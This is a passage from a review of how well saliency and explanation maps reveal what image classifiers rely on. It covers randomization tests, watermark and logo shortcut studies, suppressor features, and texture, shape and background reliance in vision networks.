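By 2025, papers proposing new methods routinely included the randomization test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) and *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) both report that their maps change greatly when a vision transformer's weights are randomized. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) describes the order in which a map decays on VGG-16. In a photograph of a sea lion, the animal's shape disappears first and the edges last, because the lower layers, which respond to edges, are randomized last. Someone who stopped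 the test halfway would still see the edges and might wrongly conclude that the method had failed.

The result of a randomization test can depend on the similarity measure. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) tested a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation by randomizing the last three layers of VGG-16. The rank correlation stayed at about 1.00 and the HOG measure at about 0.99, while SSIM fell to around 0.5. Rank correlation and HOG therefore suggest that the map does not depend on these layers, while SSIM suggests that it does.

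*qZACH-ViT* (2026) found a larger discrepancy in a vision transformer that produces a map as part of its own computation. Cosine similarity treats each map as a list of numbers and compares their directions. After complete randomization, the cosine similarity between the old and new maps was still 0.963, but the rank correlation was negative, and the top tenth of the patches overlapped by only 10.9%, about what chance would give. Smooth maps with only positive values easily produce this result. If two regions have the values 10 and 11 before randomization and 11 and 10 afterwards, the cosine similarity is 0.995 although the ranking has reversed. The ranking is the relevant measure for a reader who wants to know which region matters most.

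Some maps still survive randomization in recent tests. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) applied a version of layer-wise relevance propagation to a vision transformer and found that the maps before and after complete randomization had a rank correlation of 0.45 in magnitude, the highest of all the methods tested on that network. Relevance propagation sends the model's output score back to the pixels along many paths through the network. Unlike earlier tests, the paper also compares the distribution of these paths before and after randomization. The distribution changed about as much as it differs between two random networks, even where the maps stayed similar. A method can therefore use the weights at every step and still lose most of that information when it adds up the paths to make a map.

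### What passing and failing establish

Failing the test is more informative than passing it, provided that every layer was randomized and the comparison used the values a reader sees. A map that fails can't help someone distinguish the trained network from an untrained one on those images, so it can't show what the network learned from training. Before drawing this conclusion, researchers have to rule out the possibility that both networks respond to the same region because the image contains little else. Images with two objects, like those of Yona and Greenfeld, are better for ruling this out than images of single digits.

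A map that stays the same when the model's learning is destroyed may still highlight a region that the trained model relies on. An edge filter would trace an ibex's horns regardless of the classifier, and an animal classifier may well rely on those horns.

Passing these tests shows only that a map depends on the model's weights, so *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the tests necessary but not sufficient. Greater dependence on the weights also does not ensure that a map highlights the object. In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) compared 11 networks and found that pretraining on another large dataset made the maps depend more on the learned weights but did not consistently improve localization.

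A method can pass this test even if its maps are always wrong. Suppose a programming error makes a method mark the tag for the animal classifier, the animal for the tag classifier, and scattered dots for an untrained network. Its maps change completely when the weights become random, but for both trained classifiers it marks the part of the photograph that the classifier ignores.

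## Do explanation maps mark informative features or striking ones?

Even a map that depends on a network's weights may fail to find *shortcuts*, which is what people most often use these maps for. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training photographs but not where the network is later used, like the red tags in the ibex photographs. A map can reveal that the tag is a shortcut only if it marks the tag because the network relies on it, not just because the tag is red.

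### The tag on the horse photographs

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reports the best-known success of explanation maps. It compares a deep network with a Fisher-vector model, an older kind of classifier that works from statistics of small image patches. Both recognised horses well in PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs. Layer-wise relevance propagation marked the horse and rider for the deep network, but for the Fisher-vector model it marked the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs carry a photographer's watermark.

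Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the photographs. Cutting out the watermark considerably weakened the Fisher-vector model's decision but barely changed the deep network's. Pasting the watermark onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the Fisher-vector model's answer from "car" to "horse". Researchers call this kind of behaviour a *Clever Hans* effect, after a horse that seemed to understand human language but was reading the faces of the people asking the questions (*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, 2024).

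Editing the images showed that the Fisher-vector model relied on the watermark, and the map showed the researchers where to edit. But a watermark has sharp edges and often differs in brightness from the picture beneath it, so the map might have highlighted it even if the model had not relied on it. The deep network is a partial check, because maps that depended only on the picture would have looked the same for both models. The models are of different kinds, though, and relevance propagation runs through them differently, so the contrast between their maps may not be due to reliance alone. A better check would compare maps from networks of the same kind, some trained with an informative watermark and some without.

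### Three training sets and one logo

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, carried out this check with 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They laid a pale, translucent logo with a line of text over the upper part of some photographs and made three versions of the collection:

- In the *confounded* version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats carry the logo, so a photograph with the logo has an 80% chance of showing a dog.
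- In the *balanced* version, half of the dogs and half of the cats carry it, so it contains no information about the label.
- In the *no-watermark* version, no photograph carries it.

They trained the same type of small convolutional network on each version, using five random splits of the photographs and five sets of starting weights, and tested every network on all three versions. The scores below are AUCs, here the share of dog–cat pairs in which the network gives the dog a higher "dog" score than the cat.

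| Training photographs | Confounded test | Balanced test | No-watermark test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 92.3% | 79.0% | 86.3% |
| Balanced | 88.7% | 88.6% | 89.2% |
| No watermark | 84.7% | 87.1% | 89.8% |

The confounded networks lost 13 points when the logo stopped predicting the label, so they had learned a shortcut. The balanced networks did about equally well everywhere.

Next came the maps. Clark and colleagues took 1,440 test photographs, each with and without the logo, and applied five methods: Integrated Gradients, the ε-rule and the αβ-rule of relevance propagation, the deconvolutional network's backward rule, and Gradient SHAP, a relative of Integrated Gradients that uses random sampling. They also used two model-free baselines, a Laplace edge filter and the pixel values of the photograph itself. After dropping the signs, they computed

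R = (average importance of a logo pixel) / (average importance of any pixel in the image).

If the logo's pixels get twice the average importance, R is 2. If maps follow information, R should be clearly higher for the confounded networks than for the others. If they follow whatever stands out, R should depend mainly on whether the logo is in the picture. For cats with the logo, the averages were:

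| Method | Confounded networks | Balanced networks | No-watermark networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| ε-rule | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| αβ-rule | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |
| Laplace filter | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| Photograph itself | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 |

On the same cats without the logo, R was between 0.99 and 1.24 for all five methods, so the logo raised R for every network. It raised R most for the networks that had never seen it in training. The confounded networks' values were only slightly higher than the balanced networks'. Someone inspecting a balanced network would see a bright logo in the map and could easily conclude that the network had learned a shortcut.

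In the confounded photographs, the logo's absence from its fixed position was also informative, because it suggested a cat. A map that marks informative features should therefore have highlighted the empty spot, but none of the methods did so to any great extent. The results were similar when Clark and colleagues put the logo in random places.

Whether the photograph contained the logo explained 45% to 67% of the variance in R, depending on the method. Whether the network's training set was confounded or balanced explained 2% or 3%.

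The second figure makes the maps look worse than they are, because the calculation pools photographs with and without the logo. Suppose R were always 1.0 for photographs without the logo, and for photographs with it, always 1.7 in balanced networks and 1.9 in confounded ones. Anyone could then tell the two kinds of network apart from a single photograph with the logo, yet the training set would explain only 1.5% of the variance and the logo's presence 97%. But in the real data, R also varied widely from photograph to photograph, and the distributions for the two kinds of network overlapped so much that they were hard to tell apart by eye, except with the αβ-rule. A user with only one network also has nothing to compare its R value with.

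### The same pictures with the numbers reversed

In another experiment, Clark and colleagues stored the photographs with 0 as the brightest value and 1 as the darkest, then retrained the networks. The pictures looked the same as before, and the networks performed almost identically. The confounded networks again scored about 92% on confounded photographs and 78% on balanced ones, so they still relied on the logo.

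With Gradient SHAP and the ε-rule, the logo now lowered R for all networks. With Integrated Gradients, it did so for the confounded and balanced networks. These methods multiply by the pixel value, which is close to zero for the pale logo. Deconvolution and the αβ-rule still gave the logo more importance than the same area without it, as the Laplace filter did.

An engineer could find or miss a confounded network's shortcut depending on how brightness is stored, which matters more in practice than the variance figures. Each map may be correct for its own comparison, with a black image or a white one, but an engineer looking for shortcuts usually has neither comparison in mind.

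A second study changed the brightness of whole photographs, using 15,000 of animals and 15,000 of vehicles. It described each pixel by its hue, lightness and saturation. In the confounded version, the researchers darkened half of the animal photographs and brightened half of the vehicle photographs. Networks trained on this version scored 96.8%, but only 64.3% when darkening and brightening were equally common in both classes.

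Dark and bright pictures were equally informative for these networks, so a map that marks informative features should have given lightness extra importance in both. Four of the five methods gave lightness more importance in brightened pictures and less in darkened ones, regardless of the training set. Only deconvolution showed the desired pattern, with values that rose for both kinds of picture in the confounded networks and did not change noticeably in the others. But it had not distinguished the networks in the logo study, so this success may not carry over to other features.

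### Could the maps have been right about the logo?

Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps depend far more on which structures are salient in the test image than on anything the networks learned. Their experiments clearly show that a bright patch in a map is poor evidence that a feature is informative, but they show less clearly that the maps misrepresent what the networks rely on, because a network can rely on a feature that carries no information.

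The no-watermark networks were probably influenced by the logo. Their AUC fell from 89.8% on photographs without the logo to 87.1% on the balanced test set and 84.7% on the confounded one. The larger fall was on the confounded set, where most of the logos were on dogs, which suggests that the logo pushed scores towards "cat". If the logo had only hidden parts of the animals, the two falls should have been similar, because half of the photographs in each set carry it. Such a push would be unsurprising in networks that had filters for fur and whiskers but had never learned to ignore white lettering. If it happened, a map that marks the logo would be correct about these networks.

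The balanced networks also fit this reading, since they had learned to cope with the logo and had the lowest R with every method. The confounded networks fit it less well. Their large drop in AUC on the balanced test set suggests that they relied on the logo more than the no-watermark networks did, yet the maps gave it less importance. But AUC measures the logo's effect only indirectly. A direct test would compare each network's class scores for the same photograph with and without the logo. Clark and colleagues had the necessary pairs of photographs but report only the differences between the maps.

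Other features of the study limit how far it generalises. All the networks had just three rounds of convolution. The researchers ran the methods with default settings and did not test the plain gradient, Grad-CAM or occlusion. They also used absolute values throughout. The logo should count consistently as evidence for "dog" in a confounded network, while its positive and negative contributions might cancel in a balanced one, and absolute values hide this difference. The researchers controlled the logo but not the animals, and they acknowledge that the cats and dogs may have received even more importance than the logo in some pictures.

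Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, had already come closer to the missing test. In each of three sets of training images (hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs), they added a text tag to one class. To check whether a network relied on the tag, they added it to untagged images that the network had assigned to other classes and measured what percentage switched to the tagged class. They called a network reliant if more than 85% switched, and normal if fewer than 10% switched for every planted feature in the study.

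They then compared each network's maps of tagged images with an ideal map that marks only the tag, using the similarity index SSIM, on which 1 means identical:

| Method | Hands, reliant network | Hands, normal network | Dogs, reliant network | Dogs, normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
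| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On the hand X-rays, the reliant network's maps were closer to the ideal map than the normal network's with every method, so the maps did reflect something of what it had learned. On the dogs, the two networks' maps hardly differed. The tag rarely changed a normal network's answer, so these false alarms are harder to explain away than those in the logo study. The tag could still have moved the class scores, though, so some of the importance the maps gave it may be correct.

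### Suppressors

A network can also benefit from relying on an uninformative feature. A translucent logo over a dog brightens the fur beneath it. If the network can estimate the logo's brightness from pixels beside the fur, it can subtract this brightness to recover the fur's own colour. The logo is then a suppressor, like the rock whose brightness let the animal classifier cancel out the daylight.

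Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, use the same kind of example as the rock and the daylight, with x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, where s is the signal and d is noise. The best output is again x₁ − x₂, so a gradient map rates both inputs as equally important, although x₂ contains only noise. Four equally common cases show how to tell the inputs apart:

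| Signal s | Noise d | x₁ | x₂ | Output x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

x₁ averages 1 when the output is 1 and −1 when the output is −1, while x₂ averages 0 in both cases. So the covariances of the two inputs with the output are 1 and 0. In 2014, Haufe and others proposed interpreting linear models by these covariances, which they called the *pattern*, instead of by the weights.

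Suppression doesn't explain the logo study's results. R was lower for the balanced networks than for the no-watermark networks. If the maps had mainly marked suppressors, it should have been higher, because subtracting the logo could help the balanced networks, while the no-watermark networks were trained without it.

Suppressors do seem to mislead explanation methods on *XAI-TRIS*, a set of artificial images from Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023). Each image is 64 by 64 pixels and contains a T, an L or both, each made of four blocks, on a noisy background. The informative pixels are those of the shapes. In the simplest task, the network has to tell a T near the top left from an L near the bottom right. In the "rigid" task, the T or L can appear anywhere and in any of four rotations. In the XOR task, both shapes are always present, each lighter or darker than its surroundings, and the label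 depends on whether they match.

The background is independent noise at each pixel, smoothed noise, or a photograph. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels similar, so the network can use pixels just outside a shape, called suppressors, to estimate the noise under the shape and subtract it.

The researchers tested 16 explanation methods, measuring, among other things, the share of a map's total importance that falls on the informative pixels. In most cases, the methods did worse with smoothed noise than with independent noise, as one would expect if they marked suppressors. On smoothed backgrounds, a Laplace filter beat nearly all the methods in the rigid and XOR tasks.

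The filter succeeds because it removes smooth variation and keeps edges, and the shapes there have the sharpest edges. The researchers advise caution about the rigid task because they had made the shapes stand out strongly so that the networks could learn to find them. On smoothed backgrounds, the shape had a weight of 0.375 in the mixture of shape and noise, compared with 0.02 in the simplest task. So an edge filter can score best on a test of explanation methods when the informative region is also the striking one, and an explanation method that does well on such a test might be doing little more than finding edges.

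The scoring also counts every highlighted pixel outside the shapes as a mistake, even if the network relies on it. A map that correctly showed the network subtracting background noise would therefore score lower. XAI-TRIS measures how well a map finds task-informative pixels, rather than how faithful the map is to the network.

### A remedy and its price

*PatternLocal*, the method that Gjølbye and colleagues propose, extends the 2014 idea to deep networks. It works in three steps:

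1. Approximate the network near the given image by a linear formula with weights w. One way to do this is LIME, a method that hides random combinations of image parts and fits a linear formula to the resulting scores.
2. Apply the formula to the training images, which gives each an output ỹ = w·x, and give more weight to images that resemble the one in question.
3. Rate each feature i by aᵢ = Cov(xᵢ, ỹ) / (Var(ỹ) + λ), where λ is a constant that keeps the estimate stable.

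A nonlinear example shows how the third step removes a suppressor. Let the inputs be x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, and let the label depend on whether s₁ and s₂ have the same sign. The best classifier computes

(x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃) = s₁s₂.

If s₁ = 1, s₂ = 2 and d = 1, the inputs are 2, 1 and 1, and the slopes are 2, 1 and −1. The gradient gives x₃ as much importance as x₂, although x₃ is pure noise. The noise enters the three inputs with the signs plus, minus and plus, so the covariance of x₃ with the linear output is Var(d) · (2 − 1 − 1) = 0, and PatternLocal gives x₃ no importance. This calculation uses the covariances of the whole dataset. They can differ in a small neighbourhood of one image, so the result there need not be exactly zero.

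On XAI-TRIS, PatternLocal did better than the other explanation methods in the rigid and XOR tasks, but the edge filters matched or beat it in the rigid task with smoothed noise. Gjølbye and colleagues point out that the filters' advantage disappears when edges are less clear, and show examples of brain scans with artificial lesions in which the filters fail. They tuned the methods' settings on images whose informative pixels they knew, which users normally can't do. PatternLocal also needs training images that line up with one another, so it suits brain scans better than ordinary photographs.

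Removing suppressors also has a drawback. If somebody paints the rock beside the ibex, the classifier's score changes, but a map that leaves out the rock would not show that this could happen. PatternLocal is suited to finding which informative features a network uses, but not to finding what could change its output. It also does not distinguish shortcuts from other informative features, because a watermark that predicts the label is just as informative in the training data as a pair of horns.

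### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Engineers most need a saliency map when they don't know what the shortcut looks like, but they may not have an image that contains it. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that had learned to recognise sheep by a red patch in the training pictures. It classified a sheep without the patch as a cow. A Grad-CAM map of that picture can't reveal the cause, because the patch isn't there. The researchers instead traced the prediction back to the most influential training picture, and a map of that picture marked the patch.

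Adebayo and colleagues studied the problem with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned one group about possible shortcuts and left the other unwarned. For networks that relied on a shortcut, the median ratings were:

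| What participants saw | Unwarned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 3 | 2 |

TCAV measures how strongly a network responds to a concept the user has chosen in advance, such as "striped pattern". The maps made participants doubt the network more, but not enough to reject it, even after a warning. Only participants who received both a warning and TCAV scores rejected it. The researchers also tested a shortcut that doesn't stand out, blurring the backgrounds of one class's images instead of adding a tag. None of the four map methods reliably showed that the network relied on the blur, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

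They also used images without the tag to compare maps from networks that relied on it with maps from normal networks, and concluded that these maps would not alert a user to the reliance. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object that such similarity values are hard to interpret. In their trial, heat maps of pure noise scored between 0.97 and 1.00 on the three similarity measures from the earlier study, about the same as ideal heat maps.

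Their alternative is to train a second classifier on the maps. For each of three planted shortcuts (a small square, a stripe and noise over the whole image), they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They trained the second classifier to distinguish the two groups using Integrated Gradients maps from 70 networks of each kind, then tested it on maps from the remaining 30 of each. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Depending on the shortcut, the classifier was right for 72% to 83% of the maps on dSprites, a set of simple flat shapes, and 99% to 100% on 3dshapes, a set of rendered solid objects.

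On 3dshapes, the second classifier was almost as accurate with images that didn't contain the shortcut and belonged to unrelated classes. Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in the maps for these images that would help a person. So the maps contain much more information about the network than people can get from looking at them, and poor results in user studies don't prove that the information is missing. But the second classifier was trained on networks with the same shortcut it was looking for, and an engineer who has one network and doesn't know its shortcut has no such training set.

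### Comparing many maps

Lapuschkin and colleagues' *Spectral Relevance Analysis* is a less demanding way to learn more from the maps. It sorts the maps of a whole class into groups of similar ones, so a person only has to look at a few examples from each. It found four groups among the Fisher-vector model's maps of horse images. One marked the horse and rider, one marked hurdles and other riding equipment, and two marked the watermark, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones.

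It also found a shortcut in the deep network that the researchers had missed when they inspected maps from all 20 classes by hand. They had padded the borders of photographs to make them square, and the network had learned to use the mostly plain blue padding in pictures of aeroplanes. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output, which confirmed the finding. This is one of the better arguments against the view that maps only follow striking structures, since an edge filter would leave a plain blue border almost blank.

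*Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) adds up the importance that saliency maps assign within meaningful parts of each picture, then tabulates the results over many pictures. In tests on an altered version of ImageNet and a second dataset, the method revealed shortcuts that appeared in only a small fraction of the images.

Neither approach removes the effect of contrast, because a logo that lights up in every map will also light up in a group or a table. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) comes closer by comparing three networks on the same images. In one example, the first network identifies hair colour in portraits and may be using the person's gender as a shortcut. The second learns the same task from photographs in which hair colour and gender are unrelated, and the third learns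 to identify gender.

For each network, they divide the images into regions, rank the regions by importance and combine the ranks over all test images. They then measure how closely the first network's ranking agrees with the gender network's, after removing whatever the second network's ranking already explains. This should largely remove the effect of regions that rank high in all three sets of maps merely because they are bright. The agreement rose as gender and hair colour became more strongly linked in the training data, as it should if it measures reliance on the shortcut. Researchers can use the method without knowing what the shortcut looks like, but they must already suspect gender and have labels for it.

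Averaging over all images can hide a shortcut that affects only some of them or appears in different places. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) therefore make the comparison separately for each image and group the results. They tested this on five datasets, with convolutional networks and vision transformers, and found that a single dataset can contain several distinct spatial patterns with different error rates.

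They also hid the regions linked to the real task, which made classification substantially worse. Weakening the networks' internal responses in the shortcut regions while strengthening them in the task regions generally narrowed the performance gaps between groups of images. These results are better evidence for the maps than the maps' appearance is, although hiding any region full of detail might also make classification worse.

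Even on these maps, a bright patch can mark a region that both networks largely ignore. The calculation multiplies the two networks' deviations, so a region counts towards the shortcut if both rank it higher than expected or if both rank it lower. Deviations of −1.5 and −1.2 give 1.8, the same as 1.5 and 1.2.

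## Do image classifiers rely on the parts that stand out?

If networks usually relied on striking regions, a saliency map with a bright patch over a logo would often be correct, and even a conspicuity map would be a useful guess at what a classifier relies on. The guess is more likely to be right in ordinary photographs, where the labelled object tends to stand out. Beyond that, its accuracy depends on whether the features networks learn to use are the striking ones.

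### Easy features can beat better ones

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence for the guess. It distinguishes a feature's *predictivity*, which is how reliably the feature indicates the label in the training data, from its *availability*, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input.

They generated artificial data with two features, a core feature that indicated the right class 90% of the time and a shortcut that was no more reliable. They made the shortcut more available by multiplying its signal, in some tests by 64. Since the two features were correlated, even an ideal classifier would use the shortcut a little, so they measured how much more each network relied on it than the ideal classifier would. When both features were equally predictive, networks over-relied on the one with the stronger signal.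 With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut than on the core feature, even when the shortcut was less predictive. The bias grew with the number of layers and was small in linear models.

According to a derivation for wide networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, the network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product a·μ, where a is the amplification and μ is the distance of a class's average from zero, in standard deviations. A feature that is right 90% of the time has μ ≈ 1.28, and one that is right 70% of the time has μ ≈ 0.52. If the less reliable feature's signal is four times as strong, its product is 4 × 0.52 ≈ 2.1, compared with 1.28 for the other, so the network is more sensitive to the less reliable feature. The derivation approximates the ReLU network's behaviour and assumes little variation within each class, so the exact threshold may not carry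 over to real networks.

Hermann and colleagues found a similar effect in pictures of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the class. ResNet-18, a convolutional network, relied too much on the larger shape, even when its colour was the less reliable clue. They also trained the network to classify birds against different backgrounds. As the background became more predictive of the class, accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds fell much further than it would have for an ideal classifier. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background and removing the background's colour each raised accuracy on these pictures.

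Availability and conspicuity only partly overlap. Strengthening a signal resembles raising its contrast, and Hermann and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Tartaglini and others in which networks classified more by shape as the background texture grew fainter. But a large circle is highly available even though centre-surround filters respond mainly to its border. Similarly, the lake behind a duck may be the most available feature in the photograph and one of the least conspicuous. The findings therefore support the guess for contrast, but not for large, even regions.

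### Gaze maps as an extra input

Another argument for the guess is that classifiers can improve when given a map of where people look. Murabito, Spampinato and colleagues (2017), in *Top-Down Saliency Detection Driven by Visual Classification*, trained 12 people to recognise dog breeds and tracked their eyes while they identified the breeds in 9,861 photographs. Each photograph started out blurred and gradually sharpened until the viewer recognised the breed. The researchers then gave classifiers the gaze map as a fourth channel, alongside red, green and blue. In their full system, *SalClassNet*, a second network predicts the gaze map and is trained together with the classifier.

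| Classifier | Photograph only | With recorded gaze | With predicted gaze (SalClassNet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 43.4% | 47.2% | 49.0% |
| Inception | 67.1% | 68.4% | 70.5% |

The gains are real, but they are little evidence that classifiers rely on the parts that stand out, because the people whose gaze was recorded were looking for whatever distinguishes one breed from another. In the paper's examples, people who viewed the images freely looked at things that don't help to identify a dog, and their gaze shifted once they had to name the breed. The comparison also doesn't include a classifier given an ordinary conspicuity map, or just a blob in the middle of the picture. Part of SalClassNet's advantage may come from the additional network rather than from gaze.

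The features that help a classifier can also differ from the ones it already relies on. If marking the dog's muzzle raises accuracy, the original classifier was probably not using the muzzle enough.

The benefit of matching human gaze varies with the task. In *Understanding More about Human and Machine Attention in Deep Neural Networks*, Lai, Khan and colleagues (2019) studied networks with learned masks that strengthen the internal responses in some regions and weaken them in others. Networks whose masks came closer to human gaze were better at outlining salient objects and distinguishing similar categories, but forcing the masks to match gaze brought little improvement in recognising actions in videos.

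### Texture or shape?

An object's surface can identify it as well as its outline can. Conspicuity maps tend to give even textures low scores, as with the gravel slope. A classifier that relied mostly on texture would therefore use some of the object's less conspicuous parts.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 1,280 *cue-conflict* images, made by a program that repaints one picture with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People and four convolutional networks assigned each image to one of 16 categories. When their answers matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, while the networks chose it between 17.2% (VGG-16) and 42.9% (AlexNet) of the time.

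They also tested networks that can only combine evidence from separate patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to contain most outlines. Such a network's five best guesses included the correct class for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Training can reduce this preference for texture. When the researchers trained ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in the style of random paintings, which made texture useless as a clue, its share of shape answers rose from 22% to 81%.

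Later work has raised doubts about the cue-conflict test. The repainting covers the background as well as the object, so the texture fills far more of the image than the shape does. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the texture from the background raised ordinary networks' shape scores about as much as training on repainted photographs had. This fits the finding that networks favour features that cover many pixels.

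The scoring is also fragile. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a network that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. When convolutional networks could choose from all of ImageNet's classes, they named the shape's class for 4% of the images and the texture's for 21%. With a restricted list, the figures were 20% and 30%. Based on these averages, shape answers make up 16% (4/25) of all shape and texture answers with the full list and 40% (20/50) with the restricted one, for the same networks and images.

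Even a perfect conflict test would measure which cue outweighs the other, not how much the classifier relies on each. Suppose a classifier adds 5 points to a class for a matching shape and 6 for a matching texture. When the two conflict, it always picks the class that matches the texture. But in an ordinary photograph, where both match the same class, removing the shape would lower that class's score from 11 points to 6.

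Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, therefore weakened one cue at a time in ordinary photographs. They disrupted shape by shuffling tiles of the image, reduced texture by smoothing the image with a filter that keeps strong edges, or removed the colour. The table shows how much of the original accuracy remained. CLIP is a vision transformer that learned to match images with captions.

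| Viewer | Shuffled, 3 × 3 tiles | Shuffled, 6 × 6 tiles | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on *local shape*, the contours of an object's parts, and that better training reduces this dependence. But comparing the columns doesn't test shape against texture fairly, because by the researchers' own measures the smoothing left about 52% of the texture while the finer shuffling left only 18% of the shape. Shuffling also creates new edges between the tiles. Comparisons within a column are safer, and in those CLIP came closest to people.

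If networks do rely on local contours, they are more likely to rely on the parts that stand out, because contours usually have high contrast. But shape and texture mostly occupy the same part of a photograph, so a conspicuity map that covers a whole cat would mark the right location whichever cue the network used. The map couldn't show whether the network would still recognise the cat if its fur had a different texture.

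### The part behind the object

Backgrounds are a harder case for the guess that classifiers rely on the parts that stand out, because they lie outside the object. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle, and separated the objects from their backgrounds. Networks trained on backgrounds alone classified about 40% to 50% of the photographs correctly, compared with 11% for random choice.

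This shows that backgrounds are task-informative. To find out whether networks trained on whole photographs rely on them, the researchers pasted each object onto a background from another photograph of the same class or of a random class. Both versions contain traces of the cutting and pasting, so the difference in accuracy mainly reflects the information in the background:

| ResNet-50 trained on | Background from same class | Background from random class | Difference |
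|---|---|---|---|
| All of ImageNet | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 points |
| The nine classes only | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 points |

For 87.5% of the objects, the researchers found at least one background that made a network predict the background's class. This is the worst case, because they could try many backgrounds for each object. More typically, networks trained on the nine classes needed the background to classify about 35% of the photographs correctly. Both versions of ResNet-50 still recognised three-quarters of the objects on random backgrounds, so the object mattered more than the background.

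Newer networks still depend on backgrounds. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) tested 35 models, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and vision–language models such as CLIP. They removed the objects from 1,137 photographs, used a program to fill the holes with plausible scenery, and pasted in other objects. They ranked the pairings by the distance between the pasted object's class and the removed object's class. A classifier's last layer has a list of weights for each class, and they measured distance as the difference in direction between the two classes' lists, averaged over ten networks.

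Accuracy fell for all 35 models as the distance grew, by about 9 to 19 percentage points from the closest pairings to the most distant. The decline remained after the researchers controlled for the object's size, its position and how abruptly the image changed at its edge. So the surroundings can make an object harder for a network to recognise even when it stands out from them just as much, and a conspicuity map cannot represent this effect.

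However, accuracy rose with distance against some backgrounds, mostly scenes with human surroundings. Distances based on a dictionary of word meanings also produced different curves, so the steady decline holds when distance is based on how classifiers separate classes, but not for every measure of how unusual a setting is.

Bersch and colleagues also tested the backgrounds with no object pasted in. On average, six representative models named the missing object's exact class for 13.3% of these backgrounds, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. About a quarter of their wrong answers were among the 25 classes closest to the right one. In the opposite test, placing objects on plain backgrounds reduced accuracy by about 12 to 16 percentage points.

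The researchers looked inside one vision transformer to see why it failed on mismatched pictures. Most of the additional errors occurred when few patches contained evidence for the object. In other errors, many patches supported the correct class, but the network still chose a different one. So a network can detect a conspicuous object in its intermediate layers without basing its answer on it.

### Confident answers from scattered pixels

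Sometimes a network can make a confident prediction without a recognisable object or background. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) found that networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs, made confident predictions even when 95% of the image was masked. People could not make out any meaningful features in the 51 or so pixels that remained. Carter and colleagues call this *overinterpretation* and report that networks trained on ImageNet do it too.

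The pixels came unmodified from the photographs, and the patterns in them alone were enough to reach high accuracy on test images, so they were not random noise that happened to fool the network. For the same reason, a standard accuracy test can't expose the problem. Combining several networks, or hiding random parts of the input during training, reduced it.

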